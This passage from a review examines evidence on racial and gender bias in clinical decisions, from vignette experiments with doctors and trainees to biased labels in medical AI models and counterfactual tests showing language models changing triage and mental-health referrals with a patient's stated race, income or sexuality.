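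Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch pointed this out in the same journal five months later. Their reanalysis, which Dartmouth Medical School's *Dartmouth Researchers Urge Caution in Communicating Results to Public* (1999) summarises, also split the patients into four groups by race and sex. Doctors had referred 78% of Black women and 91% of each of the other three groups, so there was no general difference by race or by sex. By then the press had widely reported the 40% figure, and California Healthline's *MINORITY HEALTH* describes White House meetings and talk of congressional hearings. The original researchers and the journal's editors agreed that the odds ratios had been confusing.

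A gap of 13 percentage points for Black women is still substantial. Each group had 180 doctors, so about 140 referred the Black woman they saw, compared with about 163 in each of the other groups. But only two actresses played the Black women, and the result depended largely on the older one, according to the editors' clarification quoted in *Theory vs. Evidence* (Justman, 2025). Randomisation made the groups of doctors comparable, but it didn't control for differences between the actors. If the older actress sounded a little less worried than the others, the effect of her manner would look like an effect of race and sex.

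Justman, who is sceptical of the whole field, concludes that bad acting skewed the results, but the evidence doesn't establish that either. The doctors had rated each patient's personality, and adjusting for their ratings left the main results unchanged. Doctors could also be biased against Black women but not Black men, an idea Justman finds ludicrous, because a stereotype can apply to a combination of race and sex. Schulman and colleagues cite hospital data in which non-White women had the lowest rates of heart procedures.

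Other results from the experiment received less attention. Before seeing any exercise test results, the doctors recommended the test for 97.8% of Black patients and 93.3% of White patients. A general reluctance to investigate Black patients would have produced the opposite pattern. The doctors also judged the Black patients to be of lower social and economic status, although patients of the same age had the same listed job and insurance. Changing a patient's race also changes whatever the doctor infers from race, so an experiment of this kind measures the total effect.

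### What trainees believed about Black patients' bodies

Black children with appendicitis may have received opioids less often because some clinicians believe Black people feel less pain. *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations* (Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues, 2016) tested this among medical students at a large US public university and residents (doctors in specialist training) at several sites. Of the 418 participants, the main analysis included 222, all of them White, American-born native English speakers.

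Each trainee read two cases, a broken ankle and a kidney stone. One patient was Black and the other White, and each case indicated the patient's race with a label and a name such as Darnell or Connor. The trainees rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and wrote down what they would prescribe. The researchers counted a prescription as accurate if it included a narcotic, such as an opioid. Of ten experienced physicians they consulted, nine would have prescribed one for the ankle and eight for the kidney stone.

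The trainees then judged 15 statements about biological differences between Black and White people. Three were true, including that White people are less likely to have a stroke, and the evidence on a fourth, about bone density, was mixed. The other eleven were false. *False beliefs are associated with racial bias in pain assessment*, a later working paper by Trawalter, Hoffman and colleagues, compared the White and non-White trainees from the same survey. The table gives the percentage who rated each false statement as possibly, probably or definitely true.

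| False statement | White trainees (222) | Non-White trainees (111) |
|---|---|---|
| Black people's skin is thicker | 34% | 42% |
| Black people age more slowly | 20% | 29% |
| Black people's blood clots more quickly | 15% | 22% |
| Black people are better at detecting movement | 12% | 17% |
| Black people have stronger immune systems | 12% | 11% |
| Black people have a more sensitive sense of smell | 10% | 13% |
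| Black couples are significantly more fertile | 9% | 18% |
| Black people's nerve endings are less sensitive | 7% | 12% |
| White people have more efficient breathing | 4% | 6% |
| White people have better hearing | 3% | 3% |
| White people have larger brains | 1% | 0% |

About half of the White trainees accepted at least one of the eleven false statements, counting a rating of "possibly true" as acceptance. The average trainee accepted between one and two. Third-year students and residents accepted fewer than first- and second-year students.

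Overall, the White trainees did not rate the Black patient's pain lower or treat it less accurately. Differences appeared only when Hoffman and colleagues accounted for the trainees' beliefs. Trainees who held more false beliefs than average (one standard deviation above the mean) rated the Black patient's pain about half a point lower than the White patient's, and their prescriptions were accurate 15 percentage points less often for the Black patient. Those who held fewer false beliefs than average rated the Black patient's pain about half a point higher, and the accuracy of their prescriptions did not differ significantly between the two patients. These opposite errors in the pain ratings roughly cancelled out across the whole sample.

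Later accounts often omit this condition. *Eliminating Explicit and Implicit Biases in Health Care* says the study showed that White trainees tended to rate Black patients' pain lower and to believe that Black people have thicker skin and smaller brains. About a third of the trainees accepted the statement about skin, but only 1% accepted the one about brains.

The pain-rating result is statistically stronger than the treatment result. The link between false beliefs and unequal treatment narrowly missed significance with the two standard methods for yes-or-no outcomes (P = 0.061 and 0.054), but was significant with several other methods.

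It is also unclear whether the beliefs caused the unequal judgements. The experiment randomized which case had the Black patient but not which trainees held the beliefs, so trainees with more false beliefs may also have differed in some other way that affected their judgements. Trawalter and colleagues found that non-White trainees held the false beliefs to a similar extent, yet their beliefs did not predict any bias in pain ratings or treatment. The smaller number of non-White trainees made a link harder to detect, but the contrast with White trainees was itself statistically significant. Non-White trainees may have noticed the beliefs and corrected for them. White trainees with more false beliefs differed from other White trainees mainly in rating the White patient's pain higher, so their bias may have been extra sympathy for a patient of their own race rather than indifference to the Black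 patient.

### Treatment after seeing colleagues' estimates

Centola, Guilbeault and colleagues (2021), in *The reduction of race and gender bias in clinical treatment recommendations*, returned to filmed chest pain with 840 US clinicians, who took part through a phone app. Each clinician saw either a White man or a Black woman, both apparently 65, who followed one script and had the same abnormal ECG. The clinicians estimated the chance of a serious heart problem within 30 days, for which the best answer was 16%. They then chose between four plans:

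- aspirin and a return visit in a week, which was unsafe
- aspirin and a stress test within two or three days
- a full dose of aspirin and immediate referral to an emergency department, as guidelines recommend
- a full dose of aspirin and urgent catheterisation, which was excessive without a troponin result

Only clinicians whose final choice was the guideline plan received the $30 payment, so they had some reason to try.

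Clinicians chose the correct plan for the White man in 22% of first responses and for the Black woman in 14%. They chose the unsafe plan in 23% of responses for the man and 30% for the woman. Their estimates of the risk were equally accurate for the two patients. The difference is therefore hard to defend as sound reasoning about who is more likely to be ill, because clinicians recommended different care for what they judged to be similar risk. But the 8-point gap is small compared with the error rate for both patients, since more than three quarters of clinicians chose a wrong plan even for the White man.

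The researchers then tried to improve the decisions. They placed some clinicians in anonymous networks of 40, in which each had four contacts. After giving their first answers, these clinicians watched the film again, saw the average of their contacts' risk estimates and could revise their own answers. They did this twice and never saw which treatments their contacts had chosen. A control group watched the film the same number of times without any information from colleagues.

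In the networks, the share of clinicians choosing the guideline plan for the Black woman rose from 14% to 27%, while the share for the White man did not change significantly. By the end, the difference between the two patients was no longer significant. In the control group, the gap remained after clinicians reconsidered twice, and more of them chose the excessive plan.

The exchange worked because clinicians whose estimates were far from the correct answer of 16% revised them more than those who were already close, so the more accurate clinicians had more influence on the group. Clinicians who had first chosen the unsafe plan were more likely to switch to the guideline plan as their estimates improved. More clinicians had first chosen the unsafe plan for the Black woman, so her care had more room to improve.

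This doesn't fully explain the result. Poor risk estimates cannot have caused the original gap, because the estimates had been equally accurate for both patients. The networks seem to have corrected a general error that did more harm to one patient, and may not have changed whatever led clinicians to treat equal risks unequally. It is also less certain that the gap disappeared than that it existed at the start. Centola and colleagues ran seven rounds of the experiment and compared the averages from each, so the final test used only seven averages per patient and could easily have missed a smaller gap. Still, these clinicians received only a number, with no mention of race or gender, and that was enough to change what they recommended. A risk score from software gives clinicians the same kind of information, though they may trust it more or less than a number from their colleagues.

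The experiment cannot separate the effects of race and gender, because the two patients differed in both. Suppose the researchers had added a White woman and a Black man. If clinicians had then chosen the guideline plan for 14% of the White women and 22% of the Black men, gender would explain the whole gap. If those two figures had been reversed, the result would point to race. If both had been 22%, only Black women would have been at a disadvantage, as in the 1999 experiment. There was also only one film of each patient, so differences between the individual actors could also explain the gap.

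### Measuring the clinician's associations

Other researchers have tried to identify which clinicians are biased. They usually use the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort faces and words as fast as they can with two keys. In one round, White faces share a key with pleasant words and Black faces share a key with unpleasant ones. In another, the pairing is reversed. Someone who is faster with the first pairing is scored as having an implicit preference for White people.

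In *Implicit Bias Among Physicians and Its Prediction of Thrombolysis Decisions* (2007), Green, Carney and colleagues gave 287 residents in Atlanta and Boston a case of a man with an acute coronary syndrome, randomly described as Black or White. The residents decided whether to give him clot-dissolving drugs (thrombolysis). When asked directly, they expressed no preference for White or Black patients, but their scores on tests of implicit bias favoured White people on average. The stronger a resident's implicit preference for White people, the more likely they were to treat a White patient and to withhold treatment from a Black one.

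Later studies have mostly failed to find such a link. In a 2017 review by Dehon and colleagues, only two of nine vignette studies found a significant relationship between implicit bias and clinical decisions. Justman quotes a 2018 review by Maina and colleagues that counted four studies that found a relationship between implicit bias and care and eight that did not. Some of the positive results are also weak. Janice Sabin and Anthony Greenwald, one of the test's inventors, examined paediatricians' decisions about four conditions and found the expected link only for pain after surgery. If there were no real link for any of four independent conditions, chance would still produce at least one significant result nearly one time in five.

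Justman argues that this record undermines the theory of implicit bias. If bias operates automatically, it should affect decisions regularly, and a theory that fits a link, no link or a reversed link explains nothing. This is a fair criticism of the strongest claims for implicit bias, but it is a weaker argument against the possibility that clinicians treat patients unequally, because a reaction-time test may be a poor way to identify those who do. The 2021 chest pain experiment found differences in recommendations between patients without measuring the clinicians' associations.

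More specific beliefs may predict behaviour better than general implicit preferences do. *Clinician Bias and Patient Experience in Cancer Genetic Counseling* compared counsellors' attitudes with their patients' ratings. The counsellors' implicit scores were not significantly related to Black patients' ratings, but their openly stated stereotypes about patients in medical settings were. This fits the pain study, where the beliefs that mattered were also about medicine. However, in a recent survey of 218 vascular specialists, *Implicit Racial Bias and Unintentional Harm in Vascular Care*, 72% had an implicit preference for White people, and this preference was associated with recommending low-value care to Black patients. Bias can therefore lead to the wrong treatment as well as too little treatment.

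### Why the results vary

Many of these experiments are too small to detect a moderate difference. Suppose clinicians choose the right plan for 22% of White men and 14% of Black women. An experiment with 190 clinicians in each group would miss that gap nearly half the time. Schulman and colleagues planned their study to detect a difference of 15 percentage points with 288 doctors at each of two meetings. A null result from a few hundred clinicians can rule out a very large bias, but not one the size of the gap in the 2021 experiment.

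The choice of condition matters too. If nearly every doctor agrees on what to do, the patient's race can make little difference. Clinicians may also hold a stereotype about one illness or drug but not another, which might be why the US emergency records showed a racial gap for appendicitis but not for broken limbs. *Implicit bias in healthcare professionals* summarises an experiment by Burgess and colleagues in which the patient's race alone had no significant effect on the decisions of 382 general physicians. But the physicians were more willing to prescribe a Black patient a higher dose or a stronger opioid if the patient behaved in a "challenging" way.

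The details of the case can also remove the reason for a bias. *Unconscious Bias among Health Professionals* describes a study by Hull and colleagues in which physicians expected a Black patient to take an HIV prevention drug less reliably than a White patient, and were therefore less willing to discuss it. The same physicians might have treated the two patients alike if the vignette had said the patient never missed a tablet.

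Bias can affect a doctor's estimate of the risk, the treatment, or both, so the result depends on which of these the researchers measure. In the 2021 experiment, clinicians estimated the two patients' risk equally well but recommended different treatment. Justman describes a study by Musey and Kline of real emergency patients, in which doctors underestimated the risk of an acute coronary syndrome in Black patients but did not treat them significantly differently. Researchers also have to decide what counts as good care. In 1999 they counted a referral for catheterisation as the better outcome, but in 2021 they counted urgent catheterisation as a wrong answer because the patient had not yet had the tests that would justify it.

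Clinicians may also behave differently when they know they are being studied. A participant who reads about an "African-American male" and then a "Caucasian male" can guess the purpose and take extra care to be fair. This could explain why trainees with few false beliefs rated the Black patient's pain higher, though Hoffman and colleagues note that Black patients do tend to report more pain, so these trainees may have been applying what they had learned. The purpose is harder to guess when a film shows the patient's race without naming it and each clinician sees only one patient. Even then, participants have time to think and no other patients waiting.

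Fiscella, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Is physician implicit bias associated with differences in care by patient race*, avoided much of this problem by sending actors into real clinics. Ninety primary care doctors and cancer specialists had agreed to the visits, without knowing when the actors would come or what they would look like. The actors, all men, said they had advanced lung cancer and uncontrolled bone pain despite taking more than the prescribed dose of their painkillers. The researchers randomly assigned each doctor to see either Black or White actors. When asked afterwards, doctors identified the actor in only 15% of visits, and leaving those visits out did not change the findings.

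Doctors prescribed an opioid in 78% of visits by White actors and 70% of visits by Black actors. The researchers mainly wanted to know how prescribing related to the doctors' implicit association scores, which they measured after the visits. Doctors with a stronger implicit preference for White people tended to prescribe opioids more often to the White actors and slightly less often to the Black actors. Neither trend was significant separately, but the difference between them was. The study was small, its version of the association test had not been validated, and the researchers examined several outcomes without correcting for multiple comparisons. Differences in one of those outcomes, how much the doctor dominated the conversation, did not follow the predicted pattern.

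Doctors with low scores favoured the Black actors, much as trainees with few false beliefs had rated the Black patient's pain higher. Fiscella and colleagues had not expected this and suggest that some doctors may overcompensate to avoid appearing biased. If both patterns are real, an experiment can find little or no average difference between Black and White patients even though many of its doctors treat them differently, some favouring Black patients and others favouring White patients.

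## Predictive and imaging systems trained on past care

Developers build medical AI from records made by clinicians like those in the vignette experiments. They train a model on past patients' symptoms, test results or scans, adjusting it so that its predictions match the recorded labels as closely as possible. These labels are usually what a clinician diagnosed, ordered or wrote down, although a measure of how ill the patient was would be better.

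### How unequal care becomes an unequal model

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women come to a hospital with chest pain, and 100 of each are having a heart attack. Doctors recognise 90 of the heart attacks in men and 70 in women, so the records wrongly show no heart attack for 10 men and 30 women. A model that reproduces these records perfectly will put the average risk at 9% for men and 7% for women, although the true figure is 10% for both. If the missed women tended to have nausea, the model will also lower its risk estimates for patients with nausea. Tests on other patients from the same hospital won't expose the error, because when the model repeats a doctor's miss, its prediction matches the record and counts as correct.

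An untested patient has no test result for a model to learn from. Some developers count such patients as healthy, which has the same effect as a missed diagnosis. Others leave them out, which can make the model overestimate or underestimate risk. If doctors test women only when their symptoms are severe, the tested women will be sicker than the tested men, and a model trained only on tested patients may overestimate the risk for a typical woman with chest pain. One way to fill in the missing information is to check whether untested patients later had heart problems or died, as Mullainathan and Obermeyer did.

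Developers sometimes want to predict something that isn't recorded. A hospital database has no column for "need for care", so they use a substitute it does have, such as spending.

### Predicted cost in place of predicted illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial risk score that made this substitution. US health systems use such scores to choose patients with complicated illnesses for programmes that provide dedicated nurses and extra appointments. At the hospital in the study, the software automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3%. It referred the rest of the top 45% to their primary care doctors, who considered whether to enrol them. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015.

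The software used a year of insurance claims, without the patient's race, to predict the next year's medical costs. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, actual costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of conditions, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score.

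All these patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that Black patients still faced more practical barriers to care, such as transport and work, and that mistrust and clinicians' attitudes also played a part. The label therefore reflected the whole disparity in care, and clinician bias was only one possible cause of it. The count of chronic conditions could be biased too, since a doctor has to diagnose a condition before it appears in the record. But blood pressure readings and blood tests also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score, and any under-diagnosis of Black patients would mean that the true gap was larger.

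In the study's best-known simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off for automatic selection with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%. The swap relied on knowing how ill each patient actually was, so no model achieved that figure. To test what a model could do, the researchers trained three new ones on the hospital's data, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model rated highest.

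| Label the model predicts | Black share of selected patients | Selected patients' share of all costs | Selected patients' share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to a hospital that wants the programme to save money. The software's manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients, where Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Predicting a combination of health and cost cut this excess to 7,758.

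Doctors did little to correct the original score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if they had chosen those predicted to have the most illness. The doctors therefore closed about a tenth of the difference between 18.3% and 26.9%, although administrative rules also limited whom they could enrol.

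### Patients' own pain in place of the radiologist's grade

Training a model on a different label can also reduce bias already present in clinicians' measurements. Doctors rate knee osteoarthritis from an X-ray on a standard scale, the Kellgren–Lawrence grade. Black patients report more pain than White patients with the same grade. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI describes the same pattern in people on low incomes, who then fail to qualify for knee replacement and more often receive opioids. Either something outside the knee, such as stress, makes these patients' pain worse, or the grade misses damage inside the knee.

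Emma Pierson and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict, from the X-ray alone, how much pain each patient reported. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* gives the sample as 2,877 people for training and 1,295 for validation. According to slides published by the National Academies, adjusting for the standard grade reduced the racial gap in pain by 9%, while adjusting for the model's score reduced it by 43%. If Black patients' pain scores were 10 points worse on average, adjusting for the grade would leave a gap of about 9 points, and adjusting for the model's score would leave about 6.

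The model used only the image, so these results suggest that much of the unexplained pain comes from damage that the standard grade misses. However, a model that could recognise a Black patient's knee could predict more pain for that patient without detecting any damage. The score is therefore convincing only to the extent that it also distinguishes more painful knees from less painful ones within each racial group. Models trained without Black patients explained less of the gap than models trained on equally large but more diverse samples.

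Among patients in severe pain, using the model's score instead of the radiologist's grade would double the share of Black patients' knees that qualify for surgery. This calculation covers only eligibility, and surgery might not relieve the pain in all of those knees. Patients also can't supply the training label for every disease, because they can report pain but not a small tumour.

### Missed disease on chest X-rays

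For chest X-rays, developers usually take the labels from radiologists' reports. Software scans each report for named diseases and marks the image "no finding" if it detects none. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on three US collections totaling 707,626 images. They measured how often the models classified a patient as healthy when the label listed a disease.

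The Boston collection was the only one of the three with data on race and insurance. In it, the models missed disease more often in women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20 and people with Medicaid, the public insurance for those on low incomes. They also missed disease more often in Hispanic women than in White women. In the third collection, from a research hospital that selects its patients, the models missed disease more often in men than in women.

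The groups with more missed disease also had fewer false alarms, so the models' errors were tilted towards labelling these patients healthy. If their images had just been harder to classify, both kinds of error should have been more common. The tilt could come from biased labels or from a real difference in how common disease is. An invented example with 1,000 men and 1,000 women shows how a real difference could produce it.

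| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with disease | 600 | 300 |
| Of these, declared healthy | 120 (20%) | 90 (30%) |
| Patients without disease | 400 | 700 |
| Of these, declared healthy | 280 (70%) | 560 (80%) |
| Share of "healthy" results that are wrong | 30% | 14% |

A woman with disease is more likely than a man with disease to be missed, but a woman's "healthy" result is more likely to be correct. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found the same pattern in their data for women and younger people, and attributed it to differences in how common disease was. They still give missed disease priority, because a patient wrongly declared healthy may wait longer for treatment. They also warn that their labels may include diseases that radiologists missed. If so, the models got credit for repeating those misses, which makes the measured gap unreliable.

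Newer models do not need disease labels. CheXzero, for example, learned by matching X-rays with the text of radiologists' reports. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared CheXzero with three radiologists on 666 images from Stanford. For the three conditions they highlight, CheXzero was about as accurate as the radiologists or better, but its rate of missed disease varied more by sex, age and race. This is one of the few direct comparisons of model and clinician bias, and it is small. Only about 5% of the images in the full Stanford collection came from Black patients, so the test set would have some 36 such images if it had the same mix. The radiologists worked without CheXzero, so the study does not show what they would have done with its advice.

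### Race in the image

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) found that models could identify patients' self-reported race from images in which radiologists see no sign of it. The paper reports AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen member of a group above a randomly chosen non-member, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The models scored 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

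The researchers could not find what the models were using to identify race. Body-mass index alone predicted it with an AUC of 0.55, recorded diseases with at most 0.61, and a combination of age, sex, disease and build with about 0.65. Removing bone-density information barely affected the models' performance. In most cases they did almost as well with one ninth of the image as with all of it, and they still succeeded after filtering had left no anatomy that a person could recognise. In 2025, Yang and colleagues asked three experienced radiologists to judge race from chest X-rays, and the radiologists did only slightly better than chance.

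Models cannot predict race accurately from every kind of medical image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that models predicted age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound videos but predicted race much less well, and that the race predictions did not carry over well to other institutions. To predict race, the models seemed to rely on other characteristics that differed between the racial groups.

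A model that can identify race may not use it to diagnose disease, but if it does, race can act as a shortcut. Suppose one hospital's records list fluid around the lungs less often for Black patients, perhaps because doctors missed it. A model could then lower its estimate of the chance of fluid for anyone whose image resembles those of Black patients, without any evidence from their lungs. Consistent with this, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* that models whose internal features held more information about patients' race, sex or age also tended to have larger gaps between groups in how often they missed disease, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.82 in the cases they report.

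### Corrections at a new hospital

The same 2024 study tested whether developers can remove these gaps. The researchers trained 3,456 models on the Boston X-rays, some with standard methods and others with corrections. One type of correction gives more weight to groups on which the model performs badly, and another penalises the model for keeping information that reveals a patient's group. The corrections worked on other patients from Boston. The standard models' rates of missed heart enlargement differed by 20 percentage points between the oldest and youngest adults, and corrected models closed this gap with similar overall accuracy. But models with smaller gaps sometimes had other flaws, such as risk estimates that were less reliable for one group than for another.

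The researchers then ran the models on X-rays from Spain, Vietnam and other parts of the United States. Models that were more accurate in Boston were also more accurate elsewhere, but models that were fairer in Boston were not as reliably fairer elsewhere. In 5 of the 16 combinations of disease and patient characteristic, the models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in 3 more the relationship was weak. In another test, a model trained at Stanford wrongly labeled sick patients as healthy at almost the same rate for men and women. On Boston patients, its error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

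A November 2026 study, *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, suggests how such changes can happen. One of its models detected 42% of cases of fluid in the lungs at the hospital that supplied its training data, but less than 1% at Stanford. At Stanford, it still tended to score patients with the condition higher than others, but almost none of their scores reached the cut-off that the developers had set using the first hospital's data. Such a shift could easily affect groups differently. If ill women's scores were just above the cut-off and ill men's were well above it, a small drop in everyone's scores would mostly cause the model to miss ill women.

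Researchers disagree about whether to remove demographic information from these models. Yang and colleagues found in 2024 that the models with the least demographic information stayed fairest in new places, on average. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) argues that removing this information can itself create bias. When a disease is more common in one group, a model that has to treat the groups alike may underestimate that group's risk. Another approach is to add synthetic images to the training data, which *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (2024) reported helped with unfamiliar data. *FairGen* (2026) tested synthetic images on three outside datasets and found that they improved some measures of fairness but worsened others.

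These tests all used stored images, and few developers do even this much testing. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of AI that reads pregnancy scans. Only 11 checked for differences between groups of mothers, and 5 of those found accuracy gaps of more than five percentage points. None had tested a correction on new patients as they arrived.

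### What notes and oximeters pass on

Models that read clinicians' notes can learn from the wording as well as the facts. In the Chicago records described earlier, Black patients' notes were much more likely to contain words such as "noncompliant". Hammaad Adam and colleagues (2022) removed explicit mentions of race from clinical notes and found that models could still identify patients' race, although human experts could not. In a simulation, models trained on these edited notes still reproduced biased treatment decisions.

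Measurements can also be wrong before they reach a model. A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a fingertip, and *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity* (Okwei, 2026) cites research by Sjoding and colleagues showing that its accuracy differs by race. Suppose a Black patient's true oxygen level is 87%, the device reads 92%, and the hospital's software raises an alarm below 90%. The software works as designed but raises no alarm. If staff then give no oxygen because of the reading, the patient will also appear in the record as never having needed it. A model trained on that record would have both a wrong input (the oxygen reading) and a wrong label (no need for oxygen).

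Even with a correct label, a model would need to work out which patients' readings were too high. Race could help, but it is a crude substitute for skin tone, and a second measurement from a blood sample would be better. In *Bias in vital signs?*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone, and measurement errors that vary with skin tone are one possible reason.

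### Race in the kidney formula

Some clinical formulas have explicitly included race. Doctors estimate kidney function from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. For years, the standard US formula gave Black patients a higher estimate than White patients with the same creatinine level. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* (Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues, 2023) traces the adjustment to studies that found racial differences in creatinine but did not account for other factors, such as diet.

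Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues argue that the race adjustment in kidney function estimates delayed Black patients' diagnosis and access to transplants. Suppose the adjustment raises a Black patient's estimate by 16%, and patients can join the transplant waiting list once their estimate falls to 20. A White patient with an estimate of 18 qualifies. A Black patient of the same age and sex with the same blood test result gets an estimate of about 21 and has to wait until the disease gets worse. Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues add that genetic differences within a racial group may be greater than those between groups.

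The argument for the adjustment is that it made estimates more accurate on average. If Black patients do tend to have more creatinine at the same level of kidney function, for whatever reason, a formula without race will underestimate their kidney function. Doctors would then diagnose kidney disease in some healthy people, prescribe too little of certain drugs and turn away suitable kidney donors. This average difference could exist despite genetic variety within groups, because two groups can overlap almost completely and still differ in the average of one measurement. But because the adjustment was based on an average, it overestimated kidney function in Black patients whose creatinine was not unusually high.

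In September 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology removed race from the calculation of kidney function. Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues list cystatin C, a second substance in the blood that indicates kidney function, among the factors that replace it. Doctors can measure cystatin C in each patient, whereas race only let them estimate from a group average. Similarly, a US calculator for the risks of vaginal birth after a caesarean replaced race with a history of high blood pressure, which explained the difference in risk between racial groups.

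Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues support using data on race to find and correct unfair treatment, rather than ignoring race altogether. They give the example of a 2014 change to the rules for kidney transplants. Black patients had often spent longer on dialysis before joining the waiting list, so the new rules counted waiting time for patients of every race from the start of dialysis if that came first. The difference between Black and White patients' rates of joining the list then narrowed, although the rates fell in all groups.

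## Language models given the same case with a different patient

In a *counterfactual test*, researchers submit one case to a language model several times and change only the patient's stated race or gender. A doctor would notice the repetition, but a language model carries no memory between separate conversations, so researchers can compare its answers directly.

### One word in a fever case

*Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) gives an example based on a real emergency visit. The patient has had a fever since a recent procedure, has no other symptoms and once had a sudden cardiac arrest. One version of the case calls him "a 47-year-old White male" and the other "a 47-year-old Black male". Working separately, five copies of Qwen3, a model that anyone can download, chose a triage level for each version from 1 (most urgent) to 5. All five put the White man at level 3. Three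 put the Black man at level 2, and two put him at level 3. Those two switched to level 2 after the copies saw one another's answers. The final decision was level 3 for the White man and level 2 for the Black man.

Wang and colleagues count a decision as changed if the decisions for the two versions are at least one level apart. A language model's output is partly random, so its answer can also change when the text stays the same. Ito, Kadomatsu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 each of 45 cases three times in *The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4*, and its triage advice was the same every time in only 36 of them.

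Researchers can deal with this noise in several ways. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, measured how often a model changed its answer to an identical request and used that as a baseline. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) switched off the random choice of words, although models set up this way can still vary between runs. Researchers can also check whether the changes mostly favour one patient. If 10 in 100 decisions change, noise alone can explain five favouring each patient, but probably not nine favouring the same one.

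### Two early verdicts on GPT-4

Ito and colleagues found no sign of racial bias in GPT-4 in March 2023. It diagnosed 44 of the 45 cases correctly when the text didn't mention race, and all 45 when the text described the patient as Black, White, Asian or Hispanic. It chose the right triage level in 30 of the 45 cases when the patient was White or Asian, and in 28 when the patient was Black or Hispanic. But these were typical cases with clear answers, and because GPT-4 diagnosed all of them correctly for every group, they couldn't reveal a difference in diagnosis. The triage result is also imprecise, since GPT-4's true triage accuracy for Black patients could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 76%.

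Travis Zack and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on writing teaching cases, diagnosing, planning treatment and judging patients. According to Young and Matthews, they found that it wrote stereotyped patients and did not reflect how diseases are distributed between groups. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) applied part of their method to two later models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Each model wrote 1,000 patient cases for each of 18 conditions. For example, if 60% of a model's HIV patients were Black and the true US share was 40%, the model would have over-represented Black patients by 20 percentage points. Both models frequently produced racial and gender stereotypes.

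The two conclusions about GPT-4 differ partly because they rest on different tasks. A model can diagnose textbook cases correctly and still produce stereotyped patients when asked to invent them.

### Small shifts in urgency, large ones in mental-health referral

Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York published a much larger counterfactual test in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, half real and half synthetic, each with 32 different descriptions of the patient. The descriptions covered race, income, housing, gender identity and sexual orientation, and the models produced more than 1.7 million answers.

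Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) reports that the models in the study more often recommended urgent care, invasive treatment or a mental-health assessment when the text described the patient as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental-health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times as often as was clinically indicated. They recommended more CT and MRI scans for patients described as having a high income, and often only basic tests or none for those described as having a low or middle income.

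*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of an earlier, smaller version of the study, gives more detail on the size of the shifts. It used 500 synthetic cases and 23 descriptions. Across all nine models, urgency scores for Black, Native American, homeless and transgender patients were only 0.015 to 0.018 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, or fewer than two extra "urgent" decisions per 100 patients. The largest effect on testing was in one version of Qwen, whose testing score was 7.4% higher for high-income patients than for patients with no description.

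The effect on mental-health referral was much larger. The models recommended an assessment about 41% more often for homeless patients and 32% more often for LGBTQIA+ patients. For a 45-year-old with back pain after lifting a heavy box, at least five of the nine models added a mental-health assessment when the text described the patient as gay, bisexual or transgender. The word "heterosexual" had the same effect, so part of the shift may come from simply mentioning sexuality. For a 70-year-old with severe chest pain that spread to the back, which can be a sign of a torn aorta, most of the models added a mental-health assessment if the patient was Black. Two physicians who reviewed these cases saw no medical reason for one.

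The preprint's 23 descriptions, nine models and four questions gave 828 possible comparisons, and about 41 of them would look significant by chance alone. That is a reason to doubt any single small shift it reported. The published version corrected for multiple comparisons, and its main differences remained.

### Teams of models that agree with one another

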